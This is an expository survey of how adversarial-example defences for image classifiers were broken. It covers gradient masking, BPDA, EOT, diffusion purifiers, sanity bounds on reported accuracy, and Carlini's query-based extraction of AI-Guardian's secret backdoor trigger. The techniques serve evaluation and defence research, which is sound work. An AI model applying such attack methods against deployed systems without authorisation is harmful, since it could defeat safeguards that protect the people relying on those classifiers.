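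Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that a bug produced incorrect results in their first attempt to break this defence. An earlier version of their report had put the defence's accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit of 8/255 to the previous round's output instead of the original image.

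When Fort reproduced the attack, the largest change to any pixel value was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, more than enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. Near-zero accuracy under changes that large was not evidence against a claim of robustness to changes of up to 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues corrected the bug and attacked the defence again within the proper budget. They give these accuracies:

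| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The fourth row explains much of the result. For that test, Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average while searching for adversarial examples, then tried the images they found on the full defence. Accuracy was more than a third lower than in the row above. CrossMax had been masking the gradients, although Fort and Lakshminarayanan had concluded from their own tests that this was very unlikely.

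The last row is based on only 100 test images, so it has a sampling margin of 6 or 7 points, which is small compared with the falls of 51 and 34 points from the AutoAttack figures. On CIFAR-10, the defence keeps about as much accuracy as a model that always gives the same answer. It retains some robustness on CIFAR-100, where such a model would keep 1%. Zhang and colleagues say that they partially broke the defence.

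Zhang and colleagues attacked networks they had trained with the public code. The larger networks behind the 72% figure were not public, and neither were the adversarially trained ones. Strictly speaking, the results refute only the 62% and 48% measured with AutoAttack on the public version. It would be surprising if a larger network of the same design kept 72% under these attacks, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't test one.

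In his reply to the first, faulty report, Fort says that a stronger version using all 54 layers of the network kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under adaptive attacks within the proper budget, though he calls the measurement preliminary. If the figure is close to 20%, it is less than half of the 48% in the original paper. Fort stresses that the remaining robustness is "non-trivial", while Zhang and colleagues stress that it is very small, but neither result supports the original claim.

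### Why human-looking gradients misled

The defence had seemed promising partly because of what attacks on it looked like. Starting from a plain grey image and following the network's gradient towards "apple" produces an image that looks like an apple with this defence, but like noise with an ordinary network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically make sense to a person. Zhang and colleagues found these recognisable images perhaps the most convincing evidence for the defence. The images suggested that an attacker could follow the gradients successfully, and that the network relied on features like those people use.

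But the demonstrations made very large changes to the images. One turned a pear into two apples with a budget of 128/255, and the images that started from grey had no tight budget. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found large spikes, caused mostly by the defence's randomness. Averaging over many random draws revealed a smoother overall slope with small spikes still on it. A search that can make large changes can follow that slope, but one confined to 8/255 easily gets stuck. Gradients that are good enough to turn a pear into apples can therefore still be poor for finding the nearest adversarial example.

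The reasoning was also flawed because a model can have human-looking gradients without being robust, even though many robust models have them. ME-Net, an earlier defence, had interpretable gradients but low robustness.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack used in the original evaluation. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

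Fort interprets the pictures differently, arguing that some successful attacks within 8/255 change what an image shows, so the model's answer is not a mistake. At a lecture, he showed the audience an altered picture of a house that the model classified as a road, and one of the sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people chose the same ones as the model.

If a change really turns a house into a road, "house" is no longer the right label, and counting the answer as an error is unfair. But two images and a short list of answers can't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their successful changes looked meaningful, such as a cat that became more like a dog, and that others did not. The original CIFAR-100 figure would hold only if the changes had altered the true class of about a third of all test images.

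### Counting breaks with a fixed threshold

Carlini and colleagues apply one rule to all the defences in the AutoAdvExBench benchmark. They count an attack as successful if it brings robust accuracy below half of clean accuracy. They prefer to report each defence's accuracy under attack, and suggest the number of successful attacks, together with the average accuracy, only for people who need a single number.

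The rule does not depend on what was claimed for a defence. If the model with the purification step has a clean accuracy of 90%, the threshold is 45%. The attacks that leave accuracy at 60% and 48% therefore do not count as breaks, although both disprove the claim of 70% and the purification step has no visible benefit under the second.

The rule can also count an attack as a success when the defence's claim was accurate. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report that a simpler CIFAR-100 network, without the combined predictions, had 65.7% clean and 25.0% robust accuracy. An attack that only reproduced their 25% would count as a success. This matters less for a benchmark of attackers, which measures how much damage each one can do.

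Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack in the benchmark does not definitively break the defence. They had to get dozens of defences running and may have chosen poor settings for some or implemented simplified versions, so an attack might succeed because of a fault in their copy. They also use one standard budget for every defence on a given dataset, so a defence could fail at a larger budget than its developers claimed it could withstand.

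The warning is in a footnote, though, and the main text regularly describes successful attacks as "breaking" defences. A reader could easily mistake the number of successful attacks for the number of refuted papers. To refute one of those papers, someone would have to repeat the attack on a faithful version of the defence, within the limits its authors set, and compare the result with their published figure.

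## Why do weak defences pass their own tests?

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it themselves before they publish it, typically with an attack that follows the model's gradient. Gradient masking can make such an attack fail even when adversarial examples exist, and the measured robust accuracy is then as high as it would be if there were none.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, is an early example. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

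pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

The temperature T is normally 1, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Papernot and colleagues trained one network at a high temperature, trained a second at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and then ran the second at temperature 1.

At a temperature of 40, a network needs a gap of 200 between two logits to be as confident as a gap of 5 makes it at a temperature of 1. If the temperature then drops to 1 but the gap stays at 200, the wrong class gets a probability of about 10 to the power of −87. Networks usually run in a number format that cannot hold positive values below about 10 to the power of −45, so this probability becomes exactly zero. The gradient of the usual loss then also becomes zero, which gives PGD no direction in which to change the input.

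Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke the defence in the same year. A simple way to break it, as Tramèr and colleagues describe, is to divide the logits by a large constant. In the example, dividing by 40 brings the gap back to 5 and restores a usable gradient. The division doesn't change which logit is largest, so any altered image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

### Missing or incorrect gradients

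Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design makes gradient masking unavoidable. One of the three forms they describe is shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains an operation whose output jumps suddenly.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one decimal place before classification. One pixel has the value 0.52, the budget is 0.05, and the classifier changes its answer when the rounded value reaches 0.6. The attacker can raise the pixel to 0.57, which rounds to 0.6, so an adversarial example exists. But a tiny change to the pixel leaves the rounded value at 0.5, so the gradient is zero. If PGD starts at 0.52, it stays there, and the evaluator counts the image as robust.

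Random starting points don't solve this. For a single pixel, one start in five would land above 0.55 and succeed by luck. If 20 pixels all had to round up, the chance of a start succeeding would be about one in 100 trillion.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets round the problem by ignoring the rounding at one point in the calculation:

1. Round the current image and classify the rounded version, exactly as the defence would.
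2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at the rounded value, here 0.5.
3. Treat the rounding as if it had changed nothing, and move the unrounded pixel in the direction of that gradient, within the budget.
4. Repeat from step 1.

If the loss rises with brightness, the pixel moves from 0.52 up to 0.57, which rounds to 0.6, and the classifier gets the image wrong. With g for the preprocessor and f for the classifier, the approximation is

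∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

The attacker has to keep the real rounding in step 1. Without it, the attack might stop at 0.54 because the classifier alone makes a mistake there, even though the defence would round 0.54 back to 0.5. Athalye and colleagues found that leaving the awkward component out of both passes made their attack useless against PixelDefend and many times weaker against a defence called thermometer encoding.

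An attacker can treat a preprocessor as if it did nothing when its output is close to its input, but other components need a different smooth substitute. Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually alters none of the digits. The original evaluation used an attack designed for this encoding, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each on-off digit with a gradual ramp in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget.

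The defence paper also combined the encoding with adversarial training and claimed 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below what the same kind of training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used to generate the training examples, which gave the model no chance to adapt to a stronger one.

Arithmetic can shatter gradients too. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that combines many small classifiers and whose code applied a sigmoid function, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in turn. The rounding errors from this chain spoiled the gradient. They removed the unnecessary operations, used a more stable loss and tried each wrong label several times, and accuracy fell from the reported 57% to under 5%. (Faults in the code of the Sabre defence, which a later section covers, also hid adversarial examples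 from its authors' attacks.)

### Gradients that change at random

A defence that draws random numbers for each input has a different gradient on every draw. Athalye and colleagues call these stochastic gradients. An attacker who uses one draw per step learns how to fool the model under those random numbers, which the model won't use again.

The remedy is to average the gradient over several draws before each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

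∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) × the sum of ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)) over k random draws tᵢ.

Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss by 1 unit on average, but single draws have a standard deviation of 5. One draw then gives the right direction about 58% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.5 and gives the right direction about 98% of the time.

Often the attacker needs far fewer draws. Against the defence that randomly switches off parts of a network, Athalye and colleagues averaged over ten draws at each step. The attack in the defence's original evaluation took only one step, based on a single draw.

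"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" tested its random resizing defence against adversarial examples made for a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and dismissed a stronger attack over many more as "computationally impossible". The defence can produce about 12,500 combinations of size and padding, but an attacker can estimate the average over them by drawing a fresh sample at each step. An attack that does this, expectation over transformation (EOT), reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

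A weak defence can also pass its own test because the attack averages the wrong thing. Mixup Inference blends each input with randomly chosen images and averages the resulting logits. The paper reported about 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 42.5% for the model without blending. Tramèr and colleagues found from the paper's code that this attack had made several adversarial examples separately and averaged the finished images. When they included the blending in every step of the attack, accuracy was 43.9%, only 1.4 points higher than without the defence.

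Averaging gradients can help an attack even when the defence has no randomness. In a k-Winners-Take-All network, the loss stays flat over a tiny region and then jumps, so the gradient at one point gives almost no information about the loss in the next region. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image at each step to estimate the overall slope. This reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

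### Gradients that vanish or explode

Some purification defences run in a loop, with each pass taking the previous pass's output. To compute the gradient of the whole loop, the computer multiplies together the effects of all the passes. Over 100 passes, shrinking the gradient by 10% each time leaves only about 0.003% of it, while enlarging it by 10% each time makes it almost 14,000 times larger.

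PixelDefend argued that vanishing gradients and the amount of computation ruled out an attack on the full defence. Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through the purification loop by using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Because the defence returns an image close to its input, they treated purification as if it changed nothing when computing gradients. Accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031 fell from the claimed 46% to 9%.

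Another remedy is reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches only among images that the purifier should leave alone. Defense-GAN shows how this works and where it can fail. It uses a generator, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image of a digit. For each input, the defence runs gradient descent to find the z whose image G(z) is closest, then classifies that image. The attacker can search over z directly for the lowest value of

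‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong and c sets the balance between the two aims. The result is an image that looks like x, fools the classifier and comes from the generator. A perfect purifier would return it unchanged. The attack has to differentiate through the generator only once, with no loop.

Athalye and colleagues found such an image every time, with changes less than one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. But the images didn't fool the real defence, because its imperfect search for the closest z moved them to slightly different ones. The researchers then used BPDA instead and reduced accuracy to 55%. Much of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness therefore came from the errors in its search.

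### Nine defences from one conference

These cases come mostly from one study. Athalye and colleagues took the papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and added the detector based on distances between neighbours. That made nine. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients:

| Defence | Form of masking | What got round it | Accuracy left |
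|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | BPDA with a ramp | 0% |
| Compression, cropping and similar changes | Shattered, some also random | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| Distance-based detector | Shattered | Confident examples that ignored the detector | 5% |
| Random switching-off of network parts | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 9% |
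| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 55% |

They count six complete breaks and one partial break, of Defense-GAN. The claims of the other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up. Where a defence was also combined with adversarial training, the table gives the accuracy of the new component alone. The combined versions kept some robustness, but PixelDefend added none to an adversarially trained classifier, and thermometer encoding made such a classifier less robust.

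The study helps explain why a long list of failed attacks can be weak evidence that a defence is robust. If every attack follows the same useless gradient, they will all fail. The next section covers simple checks that can expose this, such as whether accuracy reaches zero when the perturbation budget is unlimited.

### Thirteen defences tested with adaptive attacks

Many researchers took the advice to test against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defence papers did so in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked 13 defences from leading conferences and reduced the robustness of every one below its published figure. Most ended up no more robust than the same model without the defence. The attacks needed no new techniques, so they describe the problem as methodological.

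"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" breaks all 13 defences it examines, but this is not an estimate of how often defences fail, because the 13 were chosen to illustrate different ideas, not at random. They were, however, chosen before the results were known. The paper also says that almost all 13 defence papers had included adaptive attacks, although its own accounts of the individual defences mention at least three that hadn't.

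One of those three failed because its attack used a poor loss function. The defence trains the network so that images of each class produce internal features close to a fixed point for that class, and the network answers with the class of the nearest point. The original evaluation used PGD with the usual loss. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, much as in defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. They then replaced the logit-based loss with the distance to each wrong class's point in turn, and minimising that distance reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

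An attack's loss function can also make its images easy to detect. "The Odds are Odd" adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change in an unusual way. PGD makes the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer, while attacks that minimise the change to an image leave it so close to the boundary between classes that noise moves it back across. The logits change unusually in both cases, so the detector can flag the images. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary photograph of another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched the photograph's. They also averaged over the noise. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector, which had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, flagged none of the images.

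Other authors attacked the wrong component. One defence for MNIST compresses each digit with a Fourier-style transform and assumes that the attacker can change only a limited number of pixels. Its authors made adversarial examples for the classifier alone, then showed that compression stopped them from working. They claimed over 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues found that the compression was fully differentiable, so they could attack it and the classifier together with an existing method. Their attack typically needed to change about 15 pixels, the same number as for an undefended model.

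A more complicated defence used three networks and added up four terms to score each class. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one differed much between classes. An ordinary PGD attack on that term alone cut the classifier's accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. An even easier attack worked on CIFAR-10, because the defence was built on an ordinary pre-trained network. Changing an image so that its features in that network matched those of an image from another class fooled the classifier and its detector every time.

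The last kind of mistake is simply stopping too early. A team trained several networks together to disagree about wrong answers and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Nothing in the design looked likely to mask gradients. But the team had run PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, which is just enough to get from the original image to the edge if the direction never changes. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages:

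| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| The same with steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack added for the remaining images | 5% |
| That attack repeated several times | 0% |

Changing only the attack's step size eliminated nearly half of the reported robustness. An additional attack starts from an already misclassified image and moves towards the original, so it can find adversarial examples that projected gradient descent (PGD) misses.

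### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images, and image generators use it to turn pure noise into a picture step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed using one as a purifier, a method they called DiffPure. It first mixes the input image x with random noise n,

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n,

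and the diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. An ordinary classifier labels the result. With too little noise (α close to 1), the attacker's changes survive. With too much, the model may restore a picture of something else.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise can only bring the statistical distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. This supports the idea behind the defence, but it doesn't show how close the distributions are at the modest noise level the defence can use, so the evidence for robustness had to come from testing the defence against attacks.

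The defence is hard to attack because it is random and runs a long loop, and ordinary gradient computation has to keep every step of that loop in memory. Nie and colleagues knew this and criticised earlier purification papers for relying on approximate gradients or on attackers with no access to the model. They used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation and needs no more memory when the loop gets longer. They pointed out that the result is close to the true gradient if the numerical error is small. They reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack up to 5.44 points higher than the best adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

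Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a shortcut. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and this shorter loop fits in memory. They computed gradients through the shorter loop and tested the resulting images on the full defence. At a budget of 8/255, with 512 CIFAR-10 images, they measured these accuracies for DiffPure:

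| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack, gradients from the shorter loop | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT, gradients from the shorter loop | 46.8% |

The two PGD rows differ only in how the attacker computed the gradient, but their results differ by more than 27 points. The shorter loop gives only an approximate gradient, but the lower figure is still valid because the altered images fooled the real defence within the budget. If the figures for adversarial training are right, DiffPure no longer has its claimed lead of 5.44 points.

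BPDA, which had worked well against PixelDefend, did worst of all. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation. Simple filters and JPEG compression return an image very like the input, so treating them as if they did nothing is a good approximation. The approximation is worse for diffusion purifiers, because they substantially change even clean images.

Later papers agreed that the original test had been too weak but criticised its replacements. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients, with averaging, and found DiffPure and GDMP, a similar purifier, less robust than originally claimed. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier, argued that Lee and Kim's shortcut doesn't give the full gradient, and that another team computed exact gradients but used too few attack steps or random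 draws.

### Faults in the exact gradients

The usual way to get exact gradients through a long loop is checkpointing, which saves only the intermediate images and repeats each step of the loop when its details are needed. This works only if each repeat matches the original step. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report in *DiffBreak* that every earlier version they inspected had faults. In some, a widely used software library rounded the time values, so the repeated step gave the diffusion model a slightly different time from the original. Others did not reuse the same random numbers, which matters for purifiers that use them in their calculations.

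The most serious fault affected purifiers that use the input image to guide noise removal. The attacker's changes also affect the output through this guidance, but the earlier code left that path out of the gradient. MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance, so hardly any useful gradient remained. The MimicDiffusion paper claimed over 92% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the missing path restored, Kassis and colleagues measured about 26 to 28%, even when the classifier took a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

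Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 48.05% with one purification per image, where another team had reported 62.11%. They used only ten attack steps, compared with up to 100 in earlier work, and tested 256 images, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Their figure is close to Lee and Kim's 46.8%, although the two teams computed gradients differently.

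They also offer a theorem to explain why such attacks work. According to the theorem, an attacker who averages accurate gradients through the whole defence steers the purifier towards images that the classifier gets wrong. People had previously thought of the purifier as a fixed filter that attackers must slip past. The theorem is a good reason to expect ordinary PGD to work if the gradients are right. But it doesn't establish how far the attacker can steer the purifier within a given budget, so it can't show that the true robust accuracy is near zero.

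### What remains disputed about diffusion purification

Part of the disagreement is about how to count errors when the defence is random. Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure, paired with a larger classifier, at 8/255 and counted errors in two ways. They checked ten purifications at each attack step and counted the image as lost if any of them led to an error, or, under a less strict rule, went by the majority vote of the ten.

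| Gradients | No error in any purification | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| Full gradients, earlier team's code | 36.9% | not measured |
| Full gradients, corrected code | 17.2% | 39.5% |

The last two rows use the same rule, so comparing them shows the effect of the corrected code. The 17.2% is harder to interpret, because an attack of 100 steps gives the defence up to 1,000 chances to make a mistake, and an attacker can't make the defender draw the same random numbers again after a lucky result. Kassis and colleagues reply that spammers and phishers can resubmit an image as often as they like. They can, but a defender who expects this can take a majority vote, which requires purifying each image ten times. The 39.5% is then the more relevant figure. It is far below the robustness claimed in the DiffPure paper, but also far above zero.

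Whether an attack can reduce DiffPure's accuracy to zero depends on which changes to the image are allowed. Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise doesn't remove as easily. It left about 3% accuracy under majority voting on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. But the attack limits changes by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a person, instead of by the max norm, so it doesn't refute a claim about max-norm changes of up to 8/255. It does count against the broader hope, encouraged by Nie and colleagues, that purification would protect classifiers against unforeseen kinds of attack.

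Newer purifiers are reported to withstand this attack. *TARO* (2026) reports 90.1% accuracy for its own method on CIFAR-10, where a version of DiffPure gets 0%. The test averaged over 20 random draws per step, while Kassis and colleagues used 128. Better gradients have often lowered such figures, so a result from the method's own designers needs to be tested with an independent attack before anyone relies on it. *FlowPure* (2025) introduces another purifier but concludes that no method it tested, including its own, is practical against an attacker with full access to the gradients, with accuracy falling to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100.

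These disputes are hard to settle because strong attacks take so much computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that processed only 16 images a day on each A100, a data-centre graphics processor, even though its target was a weaker diffusion purifier with only nine steps. At that rate, one processor would need 32 days for 512 images and 625 days for the full CIFAR-10 test set. Some researchers therefore still use attacks that need less computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests its defence with BPDA and EOT because full gradients take too much computation, and leaves one slower rival out of the adaptive test. Audio purifiers may behave differently from DiffPure, but saving computation in the same way overstated DiffPure's accuracy by about 35 points.

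The problem also affects defences that don't use diffusion models. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests ways of cleaning the images that AI agents receive, mainly against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Against that attacker, plain JPEG compression kept accuracy at 40%. When the attacker knew about the compression and allowed for it, accuracy fell to 8.3%.

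## Which published results show that an evaluation failed?

Most defences are never independently attacked. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences. Readers therefore often have only the defence's own paper to judge it by. They can still spot some failed evaluations without running any code, because some published figures are mathematically impossible and others show that the attack missed adversarial examples it should have found.

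### The grey-image bound

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let g be the uniform grey image in which every pixel is 0.5. No pixel in any picture differs from 0.5 by more than 0.5, so for every image x

‖g − x‖∞ = max over pixels i of |0.5 − xᵢ| ≤ 0.5.

An attacker with a max-norm budget of 0.5 can therefore turn every test image into g. If the model labels g as a 3, it is right only on the images that originally showed a 3. If it labels g at random, its expected accuracy is a weighted average of the class shares. Either way, its expected accuracy can't exceed the share of the largest class. That share also limits true robust accuracy, which is never higher than accuracy under any one permitted attack.

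With ten equally common classes, as in CIFAR-10, the limit is 10%. For the MNIST test set it is 11.35%, because the most common digit, 1, accounts for 1,135 of the 10,000 images. The paper on the Sabre defence, which a later section covers, claimed over 60% on MNIST at this budget. As Carlini points out, the limit holds for any model and any training method, so only a mistake in the evaluation can produce a higher figure.

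At a budget of 1.0, the attacker can change any pixel to any value, and so can replace any image with any other. If a model gives at least two answers across all possible images, the attacker can always find an image that it labels wrongly, so its true robust accuracy is 0%. Raising the budget above 1.0 doesn't help the attacker further, because pixels can't leave their range.

The grey-image bound doesn't apply to a detector that rejects the grey image. At a budget of 1.0, however, the attacker can substitute an ordinary picture from another class, which the detector will accept about as often as it accepts any clean image.

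At smaller budgets, the reader has to rely more on judgement. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so high accuracy at that budget is suspicious, though not impossible.

### Contradictions in a table of results

Suppose a paper reports 96% clean accuracy on MNIST and the following accuracies under attack, all measured on the same images:

| Budget | FGSM (one step) | PGD (40 steps) | Random noise |
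|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 97% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 85% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 62% | 58% |

PGD leaves 97% accuracy at a budget of 0.2, which is higher than the clean accuracy of 96%. An attacker may always leave the image unaltered, so doing nothing would have been more effective. This attack must have corrected some of the model's mistakes. If the defence is random, or if the two accuracies were measured on different images, a gap of one point could be chance, but a gap of ten points on a large test set could not.

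PGD also does worse than FGSM in every row. An attacker with 40 steps could begin with the FGSM step and keep the result if it worked, so the extra steps should never make the attack weaker. The step size may be wrong, or the defence may be masking its gradients, since a single large step can jump over a region where small steps get stuck. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the attack's progress at each step.

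Random noise beats PGD at every budget except 0.1. Since the noise uses no information about the model, PGD must be following a misleading gradient or have a fault in its code. A similar argument applies when a black-box attack beats a white-box one, because a white-box attacker can run any black-box attack. Carlini and colleagues advise making this comparison image by image, since there should be very few images on which only the attack without gradients succeeds. They suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. The failure of attacks without gradients is only weak evidence of robustness, because these attacks often fail on randomised models too.

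PGD leaves 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.1 and 97% at 0.2. Every change permitted at 0.1 is also permitted at 0.2, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows.

All three figures in the last row violate the grey-image bound. With no limit on the changes, a working attack should reduce accuracy to 0%, so Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the plot of accuracy against budget until accuracy reaches 0%. If the curve levels off above that, the attack is failing.

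Each figure in the table is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy. That accuracy is at most 70% at a budget of 0.3, regardless of the PGD result, and at most 11.35% at 0.5.

### The 2019 checklist

Most of these checks appear in a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published with their guidelines. They included each item because it would have exposed several flawed evaluations they knew of. The list also covers things a reader has to check in a paper's text, such as whether the authors state a threat model, attack the complete defence and release their code and trained models.

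Some items concern control experiments. If a defence relies on randomness, its authors should hold the random numbers constant and attack it again. If the attack still fails, the randomness didn't stop it, and the attack probably has a fault. They should also remove the parts intended for security, keep everything else and repeat the attack. If the model still looks robust, some incidental part of the design is interfering with the attack. Anyone who invents a new attack should first show that it works on a defence already known to be weak.

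### AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian, a defence presented at the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, showed several of these warning signs. Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *AI-Guardian*, proposed planting a backdoor in the network, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular pattern in the image sets off. The defence works as follows:

1. The defender secretly chooses some pixel positions (the mask) and the values to put there (the pattern). Together they form the trigger.
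2. The defender also chooses a secret shuffling of the labels, under which 7 might become 2.
3. The network learns to give ordinary images their true labels and images with the trigger their shuffled labels.
4. In use, the server adds the trigger to every input and reverses the shuffling in the network's answer.

An attacker who has the network but not the trigger can still fool the network when the trigger is absent. Zhu and colleagues expected the trigger to override the attacker's changes once the server added it. They reported that the average attack success rate fell from 97.3% to 3.2%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.9%. The limitations they listed were that the trigger must stay secret and that the defence has no theoretical guarantee.

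*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) describes the defence as "obviously insecure" from its published results. The AI-Guardian paper claimed that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at a budget of 2.0, which is impossible because that budget is twice the full range of a pixel. (Carlini's 2024 post gives about 30% at a budget of 2.5, which is equally impossible.) On MNIST, one attack succeeded 20% of the time at a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% at 1.0.

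Zhu and colleagues also claimed that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time. Carlini called this exceptionally unlikely in 2023 and impossible in 2024. The earlier wording is more accurate, since a model could in principle classify images by their borders. But almost all MNIST digits lie entirely within the central area, so the border contains very little information about the digit.

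The defence depended on its secrets, yet the paper did not test whether an attacker could extract them by querying the model. Carlini did so in three stages:

1. **The mask.** He sent the defended model a black image, then 784 versions of it with one white pixel each. If a white pixel made no difference to the scores, the trigger was covering that position.
2. **The shuffling.** For each pair of classes, he took ten PGD steps towards a single change that would turn images of one class into the other on the network without the trigger. The network had learned to switch to the shuffled label when the trigger altered an image, so the easiest class to reach revealed the shuffling.
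3. **The pattern.** He used gradient descent to find pixel values that made his own copy of the defence give the same scores as the real one. The queries from the first stage provided enough data.

Carlini tested each stage on 100 models and recovered the secret every time. He could then attack the whole defence like any other network. On the models that Zhu and colleagues had released, at a budget of 0.25, the attack produced his chosen label on 92% of images and reduced accuracy to 0%. In his introduction, he describes this as a fall in robustness from 98% to 8%. The 8% appears to be the share of images on which the attack did not produce the chosen label, but the model misclassified those images too.

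Zhu and colleagues had argued that an attacker would need to hack the server to get the trigger. Carlini reports that they now acknowledge his attack fools their defence. His attack needed the model's score for every class, which their threat model allowed. It would be harder to use if the server returned only the top label, though he mentions another attack that needed no queries and worked almost as well.

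### Detectors that claim too much

Florian Tramèr offers a different check for detectors in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022). He proves that any robust detector can be turned into a classifier that is equally robust to perturbations half as large, though the classifier would be extremely slow.

Suppose a model can either label an image or reject it. It labels a clean image x correctly as y, and for every image within ε of x it either outputs y or rejects. The slow classifier receives an image z, searches all the images within ε/2 of z for one that the model accepts, and returns the model's label for that image.

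If an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z, this search always gives the right answer. It will find an accepted image, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of z. Any accepted image it finds is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, so its label must be y. The slow classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is thus at least as high as the detector's at ε, provided that a rejected clean image counts as an error for the detector.

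Nobody could run this classifier, because for a CIFAR-10 image and a search radius of 4/255, it might have to check about 10 to the power of 2,930 images. But if a paper claims 90% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at 16/255, it implies that such a classifier could reach 90% at 8/255, where the 2024 model on RobustBench has 73.71%. Either the detector is a breakthrough or its evaluation missed many adversarial examples.

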